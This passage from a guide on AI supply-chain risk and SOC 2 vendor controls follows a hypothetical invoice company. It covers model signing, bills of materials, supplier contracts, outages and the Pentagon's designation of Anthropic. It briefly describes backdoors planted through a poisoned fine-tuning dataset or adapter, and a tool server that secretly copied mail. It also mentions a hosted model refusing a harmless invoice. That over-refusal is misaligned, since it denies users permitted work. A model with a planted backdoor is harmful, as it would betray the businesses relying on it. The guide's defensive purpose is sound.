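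Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing and verifying a small IBM model. The signed model passed verification, but the tool reported a mismatch after Red Hat deleted the model's configuration file.

Signing the whole manifest protects against mixing files from different versions. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights from one version with the configuration from another, and every signature would be valid even though the publisher had never tested that combination.

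CoSAI recommends checking the signature right after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model from disk into memory. If the company checked only at download, an attacker who later got into its server could replace the file, and no signature check would detect the change.

The fine-tuned model matches no publisher's signature because its weights are new. The invoice company can sign the finished model itself after testing it, and set its servers to load only files with that signature, even if LedgerLab has never signed anything. The signature would show only that the company approved the file, not where it came from, but it would keep unapproved files out of production.

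Sigstore labelled *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, as alpha software. The company should test it on its largest model before relying on it in production.

### Which model hubs support signing

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes on NGC, its model hub, since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, signed versions carry a badge, and customers can download the signature and check it with the OpenSSF tool. One of NVIDIA's examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose signature shows that NVIDIA released the file but not that Meta produced it. NVIDIA signs just before publication, but CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training as well, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication.

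Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tried a more automatic approach. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. The case study names Kaggle and NGC as hubs that have integrated OMS, but also calls Kaggle's work an experiment, so the invoice company should not assume that a model on Kaggle is signed.

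Automatic signing can mislead if the hub identifies signers by account name. A stranger who registers a deleted account's name, as happened with Hugging Face names, could then produce signatures that look like the original owner's. Identifying signers by a permanent account number would avoid this.

Hugging Face instead lets publishers sign commits with GPG, an older encryption tool. According to its *Signing commits with GPG*, a signed commit shows a "Verified" badge. Without a signature, anyone who can write to a repository can attribute a change to another person, because git, the underlying system, accepts any author name. The badge authenticates the author of a change, but it does not give the customer a manifest to check when loading the model. In July 2026, the security features in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* included commit signing and several scanners, but not OMS.

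*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. The count is more than three years old, and the share may have risen since. Publishers can also upload an OMS signature to Hugging Face as a separate file next to the model, but customers would have to find the publisher's expected identity and verify the signature themselves.

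### Finding out whether a poisoned release ran

These records are most valuable when somebody reports a malicious component. In October, LiteLLM's customers had to find out whether any of their machines had installed version 1.107.0 and, if so, which secrets it could have reached. A company with a bill of materials for every build, and a log of which build ran on which machine, can answer the first question in minutes with a search. Without these records, its engineers have to inspect servers, container images and laptops one at a time, and some of the machines may no longer exist because automated builds often run on temporary ones.

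CISA expects organisations with bills of materials to respond significantly faster than those without, but gives no figures. The invoice company can measure its own speed by choosing a package version at random and timing how long it takes to list every machine that has run it.

A software bill of materials generated from source code, before the build, may record only that the application accepts LiteLLM 1.80 or later, whereas one generated after the build can show which version was included. CISA now asks authors to state the stage at which they generated the bill.

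Even a complete bill of materials for the application would omit editor plugins and build tools, which both played a part in the March attack, so the company also needs inventories of its developers' machines and build systems. It needs a list of the keys on each machine too, because a bill of materials identifies the software but not the secrets that software can access.

A poisoned dataset would be harder to trace. Suppose researchers report that someone added 300 poisoned examples to the public invoice dataset in March. The company would have to find out which version it downloaded and which of its models descend from it. It can do this quickly if it recorded the dataset's hash and each model's lineage. Otherwise, with only "public invoice dataset" on record, it may have to assume it used the poisoned version and retrain. It should hash the dataset as downloaded, before removing duplicates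 or correcting labels, because any edit changes the hash.

Warnings may also arrive late, because public vulnerability databases rarely cover datasets or adapters. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group stresses that a bill of materials does not provide enough protection by itself and has to connect to scanning tools and security advisories. Somebody at the company will probably have to check the publishers' pages for warnings about the adapter and the dataset.

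### What the company cannot list

The entry for the hosted model will always be less complete. The company can record the supplier, the model's dated name, the API endpoint, the retention setting, and the date and result of the last regression test. The G7 guidance has fields for the external APIs that a system uses and for whether anyone uses its data to improve a model. The company can name only the training datasets that the supplier has published, and under the G7 guidance it should enter the hash of the weights as unknown.

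Under CISA's guidance, a supplier that wrote the bill itself would mark the same information as withheld, because the supplier does know it. CISA expects authors to give recipients a way to ask about withheld security information. A small customer is unlikely to get a list of training data this way, but it might get a useful answer about the software that runs the model or the security of the weights.

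A hash from the supplier would add little, because the company would have no file to check against it. It would not have revealed Claude's three faults of August 2025 either, because they were not in the weights. CISA notes that hosted software changes so often that a new bill of materials for each change could overwhelm the supplier and the customer. It suggests that customers could instead fetch a snapshot of the current components through an API.

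## Managing AI suppliers under CC9.2

A bill of materials lists the components in the invoice company's application. CC9.2 concerns the people and businesses that supply those components, and what the company does when one of them causes a problem. Linford & Co quotes the 2022 wording of all thirteen CC9.2 points of focus.

The thirteen points are only guidance, so five controls that people follow can be enough, and a policy that copies every point can still fail if nobody acts on it.

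### Requirements and access

A company that follows the guidance first specifies the scope of the service, the product's specifications, each side's roles, compliance requirements and service levels. For the hosted API, the scope could be the dated model name, the endpoint and the retention setting. The specification could be a score of at least 185 on the company's 200 test invoices, the lowest score that doesn't set off its alarm. No supplier is likely to guarantee that score, so it is the company's own condition for continuing to use the model.

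The requirements for the tool server should limit what it may do. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for examining banks' use of AI. The framework creates no new requirements, and the invoice company is not a bank, but the advice is easy to apply here. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC suggests stating a system's boundaries in terms that somebody can test, rather than describing its general capabilities. For example, the company can test the limit "may write only to addresses in the customer directory", but "helps with invoice correspondence" is too vague to test.

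The company can't negotiate requirements for a file it downloaded, so it has to set its own conditions for accepting the file. For the adapter, these could be the safetensors format, a recorded hash, a licence that permits commercial use and a clean result on 1,000 past invoices. For the dataset, the company could require a suitable licence and a stated source, and have a clerk check a sample of the labels.

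To address the point on vendors' vulnerabilities and access, Linford & Co recommends recording each vendor's access at onboarding. The tool server's access to the mailbox clearly belongs in that record. Neither the gateway's makers nor the hosted API's supplier can log in to the company's systems, but the gateway's code runs beside the API key, and the hosted model's answers end up in customers' accounting software.

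The better way to evaluate each component is to ask what it could do if its maker, or someone impersonating its maker, were hostile. Checking only logins and network connections would miss altered weights in the adapter and poisoned examples in the dataset, because the company downloads each of them once and has no further contact with the publisher.

### An inventory ranked by consequences

The point on risk assessment combines an inventory, a tiered ranking and a periodic review of threats. The AICPA's examples of threats are a vendor's financial failure, security vulnerabilities, operational disruption, and failure to meet business or regulatory requirements. All four apply to the hosted API's supplier. LedgerLab, the account that published the adapter, may have no business that could fail, but its owner could delete the account or stop maintaining the adapter. The AICPA's 2020 wording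 also mentioned the vendors' own vendors, which for the hosted API means its sub-processors.

The inventory works better with one entry per use than one per supplier. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC has in mind an inventory linking each use of an AI system to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fallback arrangements. If the invoice company's marketing team started drafting blog posts with the same hosted model that reads invoices, that use would have its own entry and a much lower risk.

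EY's *How AI vulnerability discovery is rapidly reshaping SOC reporting* explains that most vendor programmes concentrate on cloud hosts, managed service providers and processors of customer data. These programmes have often put software tools, including those that build and deploy code, in a low or medium tier. EY considers this untenable because the compromise of a common tool can spread to everything connected to it. The Trivy attack supports EY's view, since most companies would have ranked a free vulnerability scanner that handles no customer data near the bottom of their lists.

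The OCC suggests classifying AI systems by their potential consequences, their autonomy and how closely people supervise them, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

Three questions capture most of this for the invoice company: what data the supplier sees, what the component can do, and how quickly the company could replace it. The company could use these rules:

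- **High:** the supplier sees customers' data, or the component can take actions or use secret keys.
- **Medium:** the component can put errors into customers' records, but a separate check would catch the costliest ones.
- **Low:** everything else.
- A component moves up a tier if the company could neither replace it nor work around it within one working day, which is the time it promises its customers.

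| Component and use | Data the supplier sees | What the component can do | Time to replace it | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted API, unusual invoices | Whole invoices, including bank accounts | Return wrong details | Days, with clerks covering | High |
| Tool server | The mailbox, if the supplier runs the server | Read invoices and send email in the company's name | Hours, because staff can do the work by hand | High |
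| Gateway package | Nothing, unless it is compromised | Read and change every prompt and answer; use the API key | Days, to connect to both models directly | High |
| Open-weight model | Nothing | Return wrong details | Weeks, with the hosted API covering | Medium |
| Adapter | Nothing | Return wrong details, perhaps only for certain payees | Weeks, with the hosted API covering | Medium |
| Invoice dataset | Nothing | Plant a backdoor during fine-tuning | Weeks, to retrain the model | Medium |
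| Hosted API, marketing drafts | Unpublished marketing text | Suggest text that a person edits | Minutes | Low |

Scoring each answer from 1 to 3 and averaging the scores would hide serious risks, though it would be simpler. The gateway might score 1 for data, 3 for what it can do and 2 for replacement. Its average would be 2, even though a compromised gateway could expose every invoice.

The medium ratings depend on the company's own precautions. The adapter can return a wrong account number, but the company holds any invoice whose account differs from the one the payee last used. That check doesn't work for a new payee, so a clerk has to confirm the first payment. If someone removed the check, or loaded the adapter from a pickle file that could run code, the adapter would move to the high tier. The company therefore has to reconsider its ratings when it changes its own application, even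 if its suppliers haven't changed anything.

### Responsibility, communication and exceptions

Under the guidance, the company names who is responsible for its vendor risks. The 2022 wording also covers changes to vendors' services, which matters for hosted models because suppliers retire versions and revise retention terms. Linford & Co advises choosing someone who knows the service. For the hosted API, that is probably the engineer who maintains the gateway, because the endpoint a programmer chooses can determine how long the supplier stores invoices, and someone in purchasing would see only the contract.

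The responsible person also has to keep records, and many companies seem weak at this. ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* reports a September 2026 survey of 261 people in financial services. While 81% agreed that their oversight matched the risk of the AI activity, only 51% were confident that they could produce documentation of it on short notice. Still, 55% of firms had strengthened their checks on AI vendors, up from 43% a year earlier.

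For communication, the hosted supplier will have a support channel and publish notices about outages, model retirements and sub-processors. The company has to subscribe to the notices, preferably with a shared address so that they still arrive after an employee leaves. For the gateway package, the equivalent is the project's security advisories. The company can test whether LedgerLab is reachable by asking about the training data before adopting the adapter. If nobody replies, the company cannot count on help later and may prefer another adapter.

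A further point covers "exception handling procedures". The AICPA uses "exception" here to mean a problem with a vendor's service or product, not an auditor's finding that a control did not work as described. Linford & Co applies the point to services that fall outside the agreed levels, but AI suppliers also cause problems that no service agreement mentions. For example, the hosted API may refuse to process a harmless invoice and return an empty answer, or a different model may answer. The company should decide in advance what its software does in each case, such as sending the invoice to a clerk and logging the event.

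The tool server needs a stricter rule. The OCC suggests that a bank may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. If the server is supposed to write to customers only about missing purchase orders, a polite payment reminder is therefore an incident. The model may have made a harmless mistake, but the reminder shows that the limits on the server don't work.

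### Reviewing performance and correcting problems

The AICPA called for periodic reviews of vendors' performance in its 2020 wording, and changed this in 2022 to reviews as often as the vendor's risk warrants. Linford & Co recommends at least one review a year, which could include reading the vendor's latest SOC 2 report, doing a security review and checking performance against agreed service levels.

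A yearly review is too infrequent for a hosted model. It would probably have missed the August 2025 configuration mistake that affected Claude for about a week. The weekly test with 200 invoices is a more useful performance review, even if the company doesn't consider it vendor management.

The company learns little by repeating the same test on downloaded weights, because they don't change. It should add recent customer invoices to the test, since those vary over time, and look for new warnings about the adapter and the dataset. It can review the gateway package at each update. To check the tool server, it could compare the mail service's log with the emails that the application asked the server to send. A hidden blind copy, like the one in postmark-mcp, would appear as an extra recipient.

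When a review finds a problem, the company needs someone to fix it by a set date. The options vary by component. If a new version of the hosted model reads invoices badly, the company can return to the previous dated version while the supplier still offers it. If the gateway has a flaw with no fix, the company can turn off the affected feature. If someone has poisoned the dataset, the company has to go back to the earlier model and retrain.

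Accepting a problem can be a reasonable way for the company to manage a risk, as long as somebody with authority records the decision, the reason and a date for reconsidering it. Without that record, others can't tell whether the company accepted the problem deliberately or neglected it.

### Ending the relationship

In the 2022 wording, procedures for ending a relationship are based on "predefined considerations" and may include the safe return of data and its removal from the vendor's systems. The invoice company could decide in advance to leave a supplier that starts training on customers' data, or to stop taking updates from a publisher whose account has a new owner. Deciding early makes it easier to act when leaving would be inconvenient.

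Hosted suppliers often keep data after the last request. If the company stopped using OpenAI on 1 March, prompts from that day could remain in the ordinary logs until 31 March. Under the Gemini API's 55-day retention period, they could remain until 25 April. The company should wait for the relevant date before telling its customers that the supplier has deleted their invoices, and mention any exceptions, such as flagged conversations.

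The company also has to remove any access the supplier still has. For the tool server, it should revoke the token at the mail service, because a token can keep working after the company uninstalls the software. For the gateway, it should remove the package from servers, container images and laptops, then replace the keys the package could read.

The adapter, like a dataset, can't be taken out of a model trained with it, so the company would have to retrain from the base model. It may still want to archive the old model in case a customer later disputes how the application read an invoice.

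### Extra points for confidentiality and privacy

A company that includes confidentiality in its SOC 2 report can use two further points. It obtains confidentiality commitments from vendors with access to confidential information, and it checks whether they comply. The vendors' commitments should be consistent with what the company has promised its customers. Suppose the invoice company promises to delete every invoice within 14 days. An API supplier that keeps prompts for up to 30 days could cause the company to break that promise, even if the supplier follows its own terms.

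Two similar points apply to privacy. Many sole traders invoice under their own names and from their home addresses, so the company handles personal information even though its customers are businesses. When a company's report covers privacy, some of this is more than guidance, because the company has to meet two separate privacy criteria unless they don't apply to its service. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists them as P6.4, on privacy commitments from vendors and other third parties, and P6.5, on vendors reporting unauthorised disclosures.

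Checking compliance is harder than obtaining the commitment. The company cannot inspect the supplier's servers to see whether it deleted a prompt, so it must rely on indirect evidence such as audit reports, account settings and the supplier's answers to questions.

### Contract terms that matter

National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests that banks consider an AI addendum to their contracts. The addendum could cover approved uses, limits on using customer data and training models, AI providers further down the chain, material changes, incident reporting, cooperation with investigations, audit rights and liability. A large bank can negotiate most of these. The invoice company probably can't get audit rights or generous liability terms from a major model supplier, so it should concentrate on the six terms below.

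| Term | What to ask for | What the company can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training use | No training on prompts or answers without written consent, including for models that detect misuse | Choose a supplier whose standard terms exclude training, and check the account settings regularly |
| Retention | A maximum period for each kind of storage, with every exception listed | Use endpoints and features that store nothing by default |
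| Model changes | Dated versions, and notice before the supplier retires or materially changes one | Record the model name in each response and run the weekly test |
| Further suppliers | A current list, notice of additions and a right to object | Subscribe to notices and read the list before adopting the service |
| Incident notice | A deadline that starts when the supplier learns of an incident that may affect the company | Limit the supplier's access and the data it receives, and set a spending cap on the API key |
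| Deletion on exit | A final date, including for backups, and written confirmation | Delete stored data through the API, revoke keys and note when the last logs expire |

A contract's wording can matter as much as the topics it covers. A 72-hour notice period may begin only when the supplier confirms that the customer's data is involved. OpenAI did not receive the affected dataset until 16 days after Mixpanel learned of its break-in. The definition of "customer data" also matters because it may exclude account details.

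"Material change" is another phrase to define. A supplier may count a new model version as material but not a new way of running the same weights, although Anthropic's experience in August 2025 suggests that a change of this kind can also make answers worse. The company could ask for notice of any change that the supplier expects to affect accuracy. It would still need its own tests, because a supplier can't report a fault it hasn't found.

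### When the supplier will not negotiate

Small customers usually accept standard terms by clicking a button. These terms differ between suppliers, so customers can compare them before building anything. They may also get better terms for the same model through a cloud platform.

Standard terms can change, so the company should save a dated copy when it accepts them and compare it with later versions. This is particularly useful for the tool server, because someone accepted its terms by clicking through them and the company may not have reviewed them since. If the company finds that the server's operator claims a right to reuse email content, it can disconnect the server and replace it within hours.

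The company can also reduce its dependence on the supplier's terms. It already sends only unusual invoices to the hosted model. For a customer with strict confidentiality needs, it could process everything with the open-weight model or clerks. This would replace a risk about the supplier's conduct with a risk about the model's origin and would probably reduce accuracy, so it may not be worthwhile for every customer.

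The company's remaining option is to promise its customers less. If its API supplier gives no deadline for reporting incidents, the company should not guarantee to notify customers within 72 hours of an incident anywhere in its supply chain, but it can promise to notify them within 72 hours of learning about one. Customers may find this less reassuring, but the company can keep the promise, and SOC 2 auditors assess the company against the commitments it makes.

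### Suppliers without a contract

Auditors could reasonably disagree about whether CC9.2 covers LedgerLab or the volunteers behind an open-source package. The argument against including them is that the AICPA's glossary defines a vendor, or supplier, as an individual or business "that is engaged to provide goods or services to the entity", and the invoice company never engaged LedgerLab. LedgerLab isn't a business partner either, because it has no involvement in the company's business dealings and hasn't agreed to cooperate with it.

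The glossary also defines a broader term, "third party", as any individual or organisation other than the company and its employees. That definition would include LedgerLab, but the AICPA wrote "vendors and business partners" in CC9.2 instead.

On the broader reading, a licence and a download are enough to create a relationship, because the publisher provides something and the company depends on it. The definition of a vendor doesn't require payment. The 2022 point on vulnerabilities also refers to "third-party access" and "third-party networks", which suggests the AICPA was concerned with outside dependencies in general. Baker Tilly mentions external datasets and APIs when it discusses SOC 2's third-party risk criteria in its advice on AI controls. However, it describes those criteria as covering "relevant third-party service providers", and the publisher of a free dataset doesn't obviously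 provide a service.

The narrower reading fits the text better. Under it, the current CC8.1 is one of several other criteria that could still apply, and Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details* gives their wording:

| Criterion | Gateway package | Adapter | Invoice dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3.2, identifying risks to the company's objectives | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| CC6.8, preventing or detecting unauthorised or malicious software | Applies | Covers code hidden in the file, but probably not altered weights | Hardly applies, unless it includes code |
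| CC7.1, detecting newly discovered vulnerabilities | Applies | Limited, because databases rarely list adapters | Limited, for the same reason |
| Current CC8.1, testing and approving changes | Applies to each update | Applies | Applies, since the criterion names data |

Together these criteria cover most of what the company should do about the gateway package, but less of what it should do about the adapter. The company would test the adapter before use and consider its risk in general terms, but none of these criteria would clearly lead the company to keep checking who controls the LedgerLab account. Under the broader reading of CC9.2, it would put LedgerLab on the vendor list and review it periodically.

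The company does not need to wait for auditors to agree. It can keep one inventory of all its components that records whether each has a contract, and link each control to CC9.2 and any other criteria that apply. The disagreement then affects only where the auditor records the results. It would matter more to a company that built its vendor list from payment records, because that list would omit free components.

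### The AICPA's 2027 draft

The AICPA's draft criteria would partly settle the question. Fitzgerald (2026) describes them in detail in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, written for Secureframe, which sells compliance software. The draft keeps the five categories and cuts the criteria from 61 to 50.

| Category | Current criteria | 2027 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Security (the common criteria) | 33 | 20 |
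| Availability | 3 | 4 |
| Processing integrity | 5 | 5 |
| Confidentiality | 2 | 3 |
| Privacy | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 61 | 50 |

Most of the reduction comes from merging overlapping common criteria. The series on control activities disappears and each later series drops by one number, so access controls become CC5 and vendor management becomes CC8. Change management grows from one criterion to three, which could matter to a company that regularly swaps models and adapters. The proposed new confidentiality criterion, C1.3, covers data disposal.

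Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, disclosure of AI-generated output and risks from automated decisions. The draft has no separate criterion for AI. Fitzgerald cites a count that found AI language in 17 of the 50 criteria, including 12 of the 20 common criteria. The AICPA is still developing guidance on applying the criteria to AI components, so auditors don't yet know how deeply to test, for example, a company's defences against poisoned data.

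### Proposed CC8.1

The proposed successor to CC9.2 is CC8.1, which has two new points of focus. One covers assessing subservice organizations, which are vendors whose controls a company needs to meet its commitments. The invoice company's server host is the clearest example, and the hosted API's supplier may be another.

The other new point is about evaluating third-party components, which the AICPA defines to include hardware, software, AI models, APIs and plugins. Fitzgerald points out that many teams track vendors by contract, so they can miss an open-source library or a model API that never went through purchasing. The draft would give auditors a clearer basis for asking how the company finds and evaluates these dependencies.

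The gateway package, the open-weight model, the hosted API and the tool server easily fit this definition. The adapter should count as part of an AI model, though a company could dispute this. Fitzgerald's examples don't include datasets, so the invoice dataset would remain an uncertain case under proposed CC8.1, even though training data and poisoning appear elsewhere in the draft.

The new point could also affect how auditors interpret the current criteria. One auditor may conclude that the AICPA is adding components because CC9.2 doesn't cover them, while another may think the AICPA is clarifying what CC9.2 has always meant. A company being audited before the change should ask which view its auditor takes.

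If the AICPA adopts the draft unchanged, a company could still meet proposed CC8.1 with different controls, but would probably find it harder to explain having no list of its models and plugins.

Business disruption, now in CC9.1, would move to proposed A1.3 in the optional availability category. The AICPA has not published a table matching old criteria to new ones, so any such table, including one that pairs CC9.2 with proposed CC8.1, is an interpretation. References to "CC8.1" in security questionnaires could be misread, because it covers change management today and would cover vendor management under the draft.

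### When the new criteria would apply

The AICPA's working group is accepting comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 and expects to finalise the criteria later that year. The criteria would apply to engagements beginning on or after 31 December 2027, with early adoption allowed. Varner (2026), of the audit firm Schellman, warns that the draft may change before its official release. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026) reports that the AICPA is also seeking comments on its criteria for the system description, the part of a SOC 2 report in which the company explains its service.

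It is unclear which criteria will apply to some Type 2 reports, because the start date depends on when the engagement begins. If the invoice company's next report covers July 2027 to June 2028, its auditor might treat the engagement as beginning before the deadline and use the current criteria, but Fitzgerald expects that firms may interpret the rule differently. The company should ask its auditor which criteria will apply before July, since an auditor can't test a component review that the company didn't carry out during the period.

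## Losing a model supplier: disruption planning under CC9.1

Even if the invoice company manages its vendors well under CC9.2, its hosted model could suddenly become unavailable. CC9.1 covers how the company prepares for such a disruption.

### The two points of focus and the Availability category

The first point of focus covers preparing a response to disruption, including another way to do the work. Hicomply's *SOC 2 Controls CC9* (2023), a paraphrase by a compliance software vendor, adds that the preparations should include monitoring and communication during response and recovery. For the invoice company, this could fit on one page: an alert when requests to the hosted API fail, a named engineer who decides when to switch, another way to read the invoices, and a draft message to customers. The page should cover ordinary outages as well as attacks.

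The other point of focus is only that the company considers insurance, so a company that gets a quote, decides not to buy and records why has addressed it.

The optional Availability category adds three criteria, which cover capacity, backup and recovery infrastructure, and testing the recovery plan. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue that maps security controls to other standards, links the infrastructure criterion (A1.2) to an alternate processing site, separate enough from the main one that the same threat is less likely to affect both. CC9.1 doesn't mention testing. The guidance under CC7.5 does, but it covers recovery from security incidents, so a plan for an ordinary outage could satisfy CC9.1 without being tested.

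### Outages

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within the same few hours. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) described outages as common but three at once as unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem and OpenAI a routing error. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis that also affected its "compute partners". Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

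OpenAI's reports concerned ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so OpenAI's API may still have worked as a fallback, but Claude's and Grok's APIs failed together. Cursor, a code editor that uses models from several suppliers, attributed its own problems that day to Claude and Grok, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

A more ordinary case came on 13 November, when Claude had two outages. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that the second, which affected the API, lasted from 13:09 to 15:38 UTC. Microsoft 365 had a separate outage that day, which broke Claude's connection to Microsoft mail and calendars. If the invoice company's shared mailbox had been on Microsoft 365, a second model might have had no invoices to read.

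An outage of two and a half hours would not break a promise to process invoices within a working day, as long as the software queues the invoices and resends them afterwards. A queue is the cheapest fallback, but it only works if the supplier comes back soon.

### Retired models, closed accounts and insolvency

OpenAI announced on 14 April 2025 that it would remove GPT-4.5 Preview from its API on 14 July. The model had come out in late February, so even a customer who adopted it on the first day had less than five months to use it. Suppliers usually give notice before retiring a model, so customers have time to plan a replacement, but they can lose that time if the notice goes to someone who has left the company.

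A supplier may close an account without notice. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), which collects status notices, includes one from 7 October 2026 about some organisations that Anthropic had wrongly paused for reaching their spending limits. Anthropic's API refused their requests. A paused customer might see a healthy status page and waste time looking for a fault in its own software. A spending cap is a sensible defence against stolen keys, but if month-end is busier than expected, it can also block requests without any mistake by the supplier. The company should set an alert well below the cap.

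Suppliers also cut off access by region. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in places it did not support, including mainland China, that it would block their API traffic from 9 July, giving them about two weeks to find an alternative.

When a supplier becomes insolvent, there may be nobody left to answer questions. Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed London company that sold AI-assisted app development, announced in May 2025 that it was entering insolvency proceedings. It supplied apps rather than models, but the invoice company would face a similar problem if its model supplier failed, so the invoice company should keep its own copies of its prompts, test invoices and results, and shouldn't assume that it could still get data deleted.

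### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can also cut customers off from a supplier whose service is working normally. The best example is a case involving the term "supply chain risk", which has a narrower meaning in US procurement law than in OWASP's list. One of the two statutes in the case defines it as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. A model that was down for a day or accidentally misread invoices would not qualify.

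Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, wanted permission for all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for some. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March.

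The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that serves other agencies. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Disruption planning is meant to finish that work before a supplier is lost. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

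Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, and that the designation violated the statute quoted above. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA).

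Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that FASCSA also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and that the majority did not require malice. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. The same is true of almost any model supplier that issues new versions, so the reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic.

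On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until it does.

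The invoice company could be affected even if it sells nothing to the government, for example if it uses Claude as its hosted model and one of its customers is a defence contractor. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that contractors whose contracts contain the FASCSA clauses may have to identify and report any direct or indirect use of Anthropic's products, and stop it if the Pentagon tells them to. Whether this applies to administrative work, such as paying bills, depends on the case. A cautious customer might ask the invoice company not to process its invoices with Claude, so the company should be able to choose the model for each customer.

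Holding a copy of the weights does not protect against a government exclusion order. In autumn 2026, three parts of the US government issued FASCSA orders excluding the Chinese developer DeepSeek from federal procurement. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order for civilian agencies, published on 20 October, describes DeepSeek's free open-source models as a threat and extends to products developed using them. A company whose open-weight fallback came from DeepSeek could still run it, but some customers could no longer accept products built with it.

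### Which fallback covers which loss

The table compares the invoice company's options. It assumes that the company has set each one up beforehand.

| Fallback | Short outage | Retired model | Closed account or region | Supplier's insolvency | Government decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue the invoices | Yes | No | Only if access returns within a day | No | No |
| Same model through a cloud platform | Sometimes | Only if the platform retires it later | Account yes, region perhaps not | Perhaps for a while | No |
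| Another supplier's model | Yes, unless both fail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the order covers both |
| Open-weight model on its own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the order covers its developer |
| Clerks | Yes | For a few days | For a few days | For a few days | For a few days |

How long clerks can cover depends on the volume. If 100 unusual invoices arrive each day and each takes five minutes, the work takes a little over eight hours, or one clerk's day. With 1,000 invoices a day, the company would need about ten clerks working on them full time.

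### How much a second supplier helps

Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier is available 99.5% of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so the supplier is down for 0.005 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours.

If a second supplier has the same availability and fails independently of the first, both are down together for 0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 = 0.22 hours a year, or about 13 minutes.

If a tenth of each supplier's outage time comes from a shared cause, both are down for 4.38 hours because of it. The remaining outages overlap by chance for about 11 minutes, so the total is about 4.6 hours. That is about a tenth of the original 43.8 hours, but 21 times as long as it would be if the outages were independent. Almost all of the remaining downtime comes from shared causes, so choosing a fallback that fails for different reasons reduces downtime more than choosing one with slightly better uptime.

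Nobody publishes the shared fraction, and it could be larger than a tenth for several reasons. Two suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud provider. When one supplier fails, its customers may rush to the other and overload it. Requests to both models also pass through the invoice company's own gateway, and if the gateway were down 0.1% of the time, that alone would add nearly nine hours of downtime a year. A failed switch has the same effect as a shared outage, so a fallback that fails one time in ten would leave the company without a model for about 4.4 hours a year.

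The illustrative 99.5% uptime is close to Claude's published figure for summer 2026 and higher than its figures for spring. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites about 99.05% for the Claude API over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and calls this substandard for business services. Anthropic's status page (2026) showed 99.17% for the 90 days to 10 June, equivalent to 73 hours of downtime a year, and 99.46% by 26 August, equivalent to 47 hours a year.

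OpenAI's status page (2026) showed 99.99% uptime for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026, which is less than 20 minutes of downtime in four months. Yet Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) counted 11 OpenAI incidents in 28 days of January. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI averages across all its models, customer tiers and error types, so a fault in one model barely changes the average. Nordic APIs also cautions that suppliers decide what appears on their status pages. The invoice company can judge its own risk better from its log of failed requests.

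An annual downtime total also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. Twenty-two outages of two hours add up to 44 hours, and a queue would handle them all, but a single 44-hour outage would break the one-working-day promise for every unusual invoice that arrived early in it. A second supplier would therefore help this company mainly during long losses of service, and annual downtime matters less than it would for a live chatbot.

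### Why a model is harder to replace than a server

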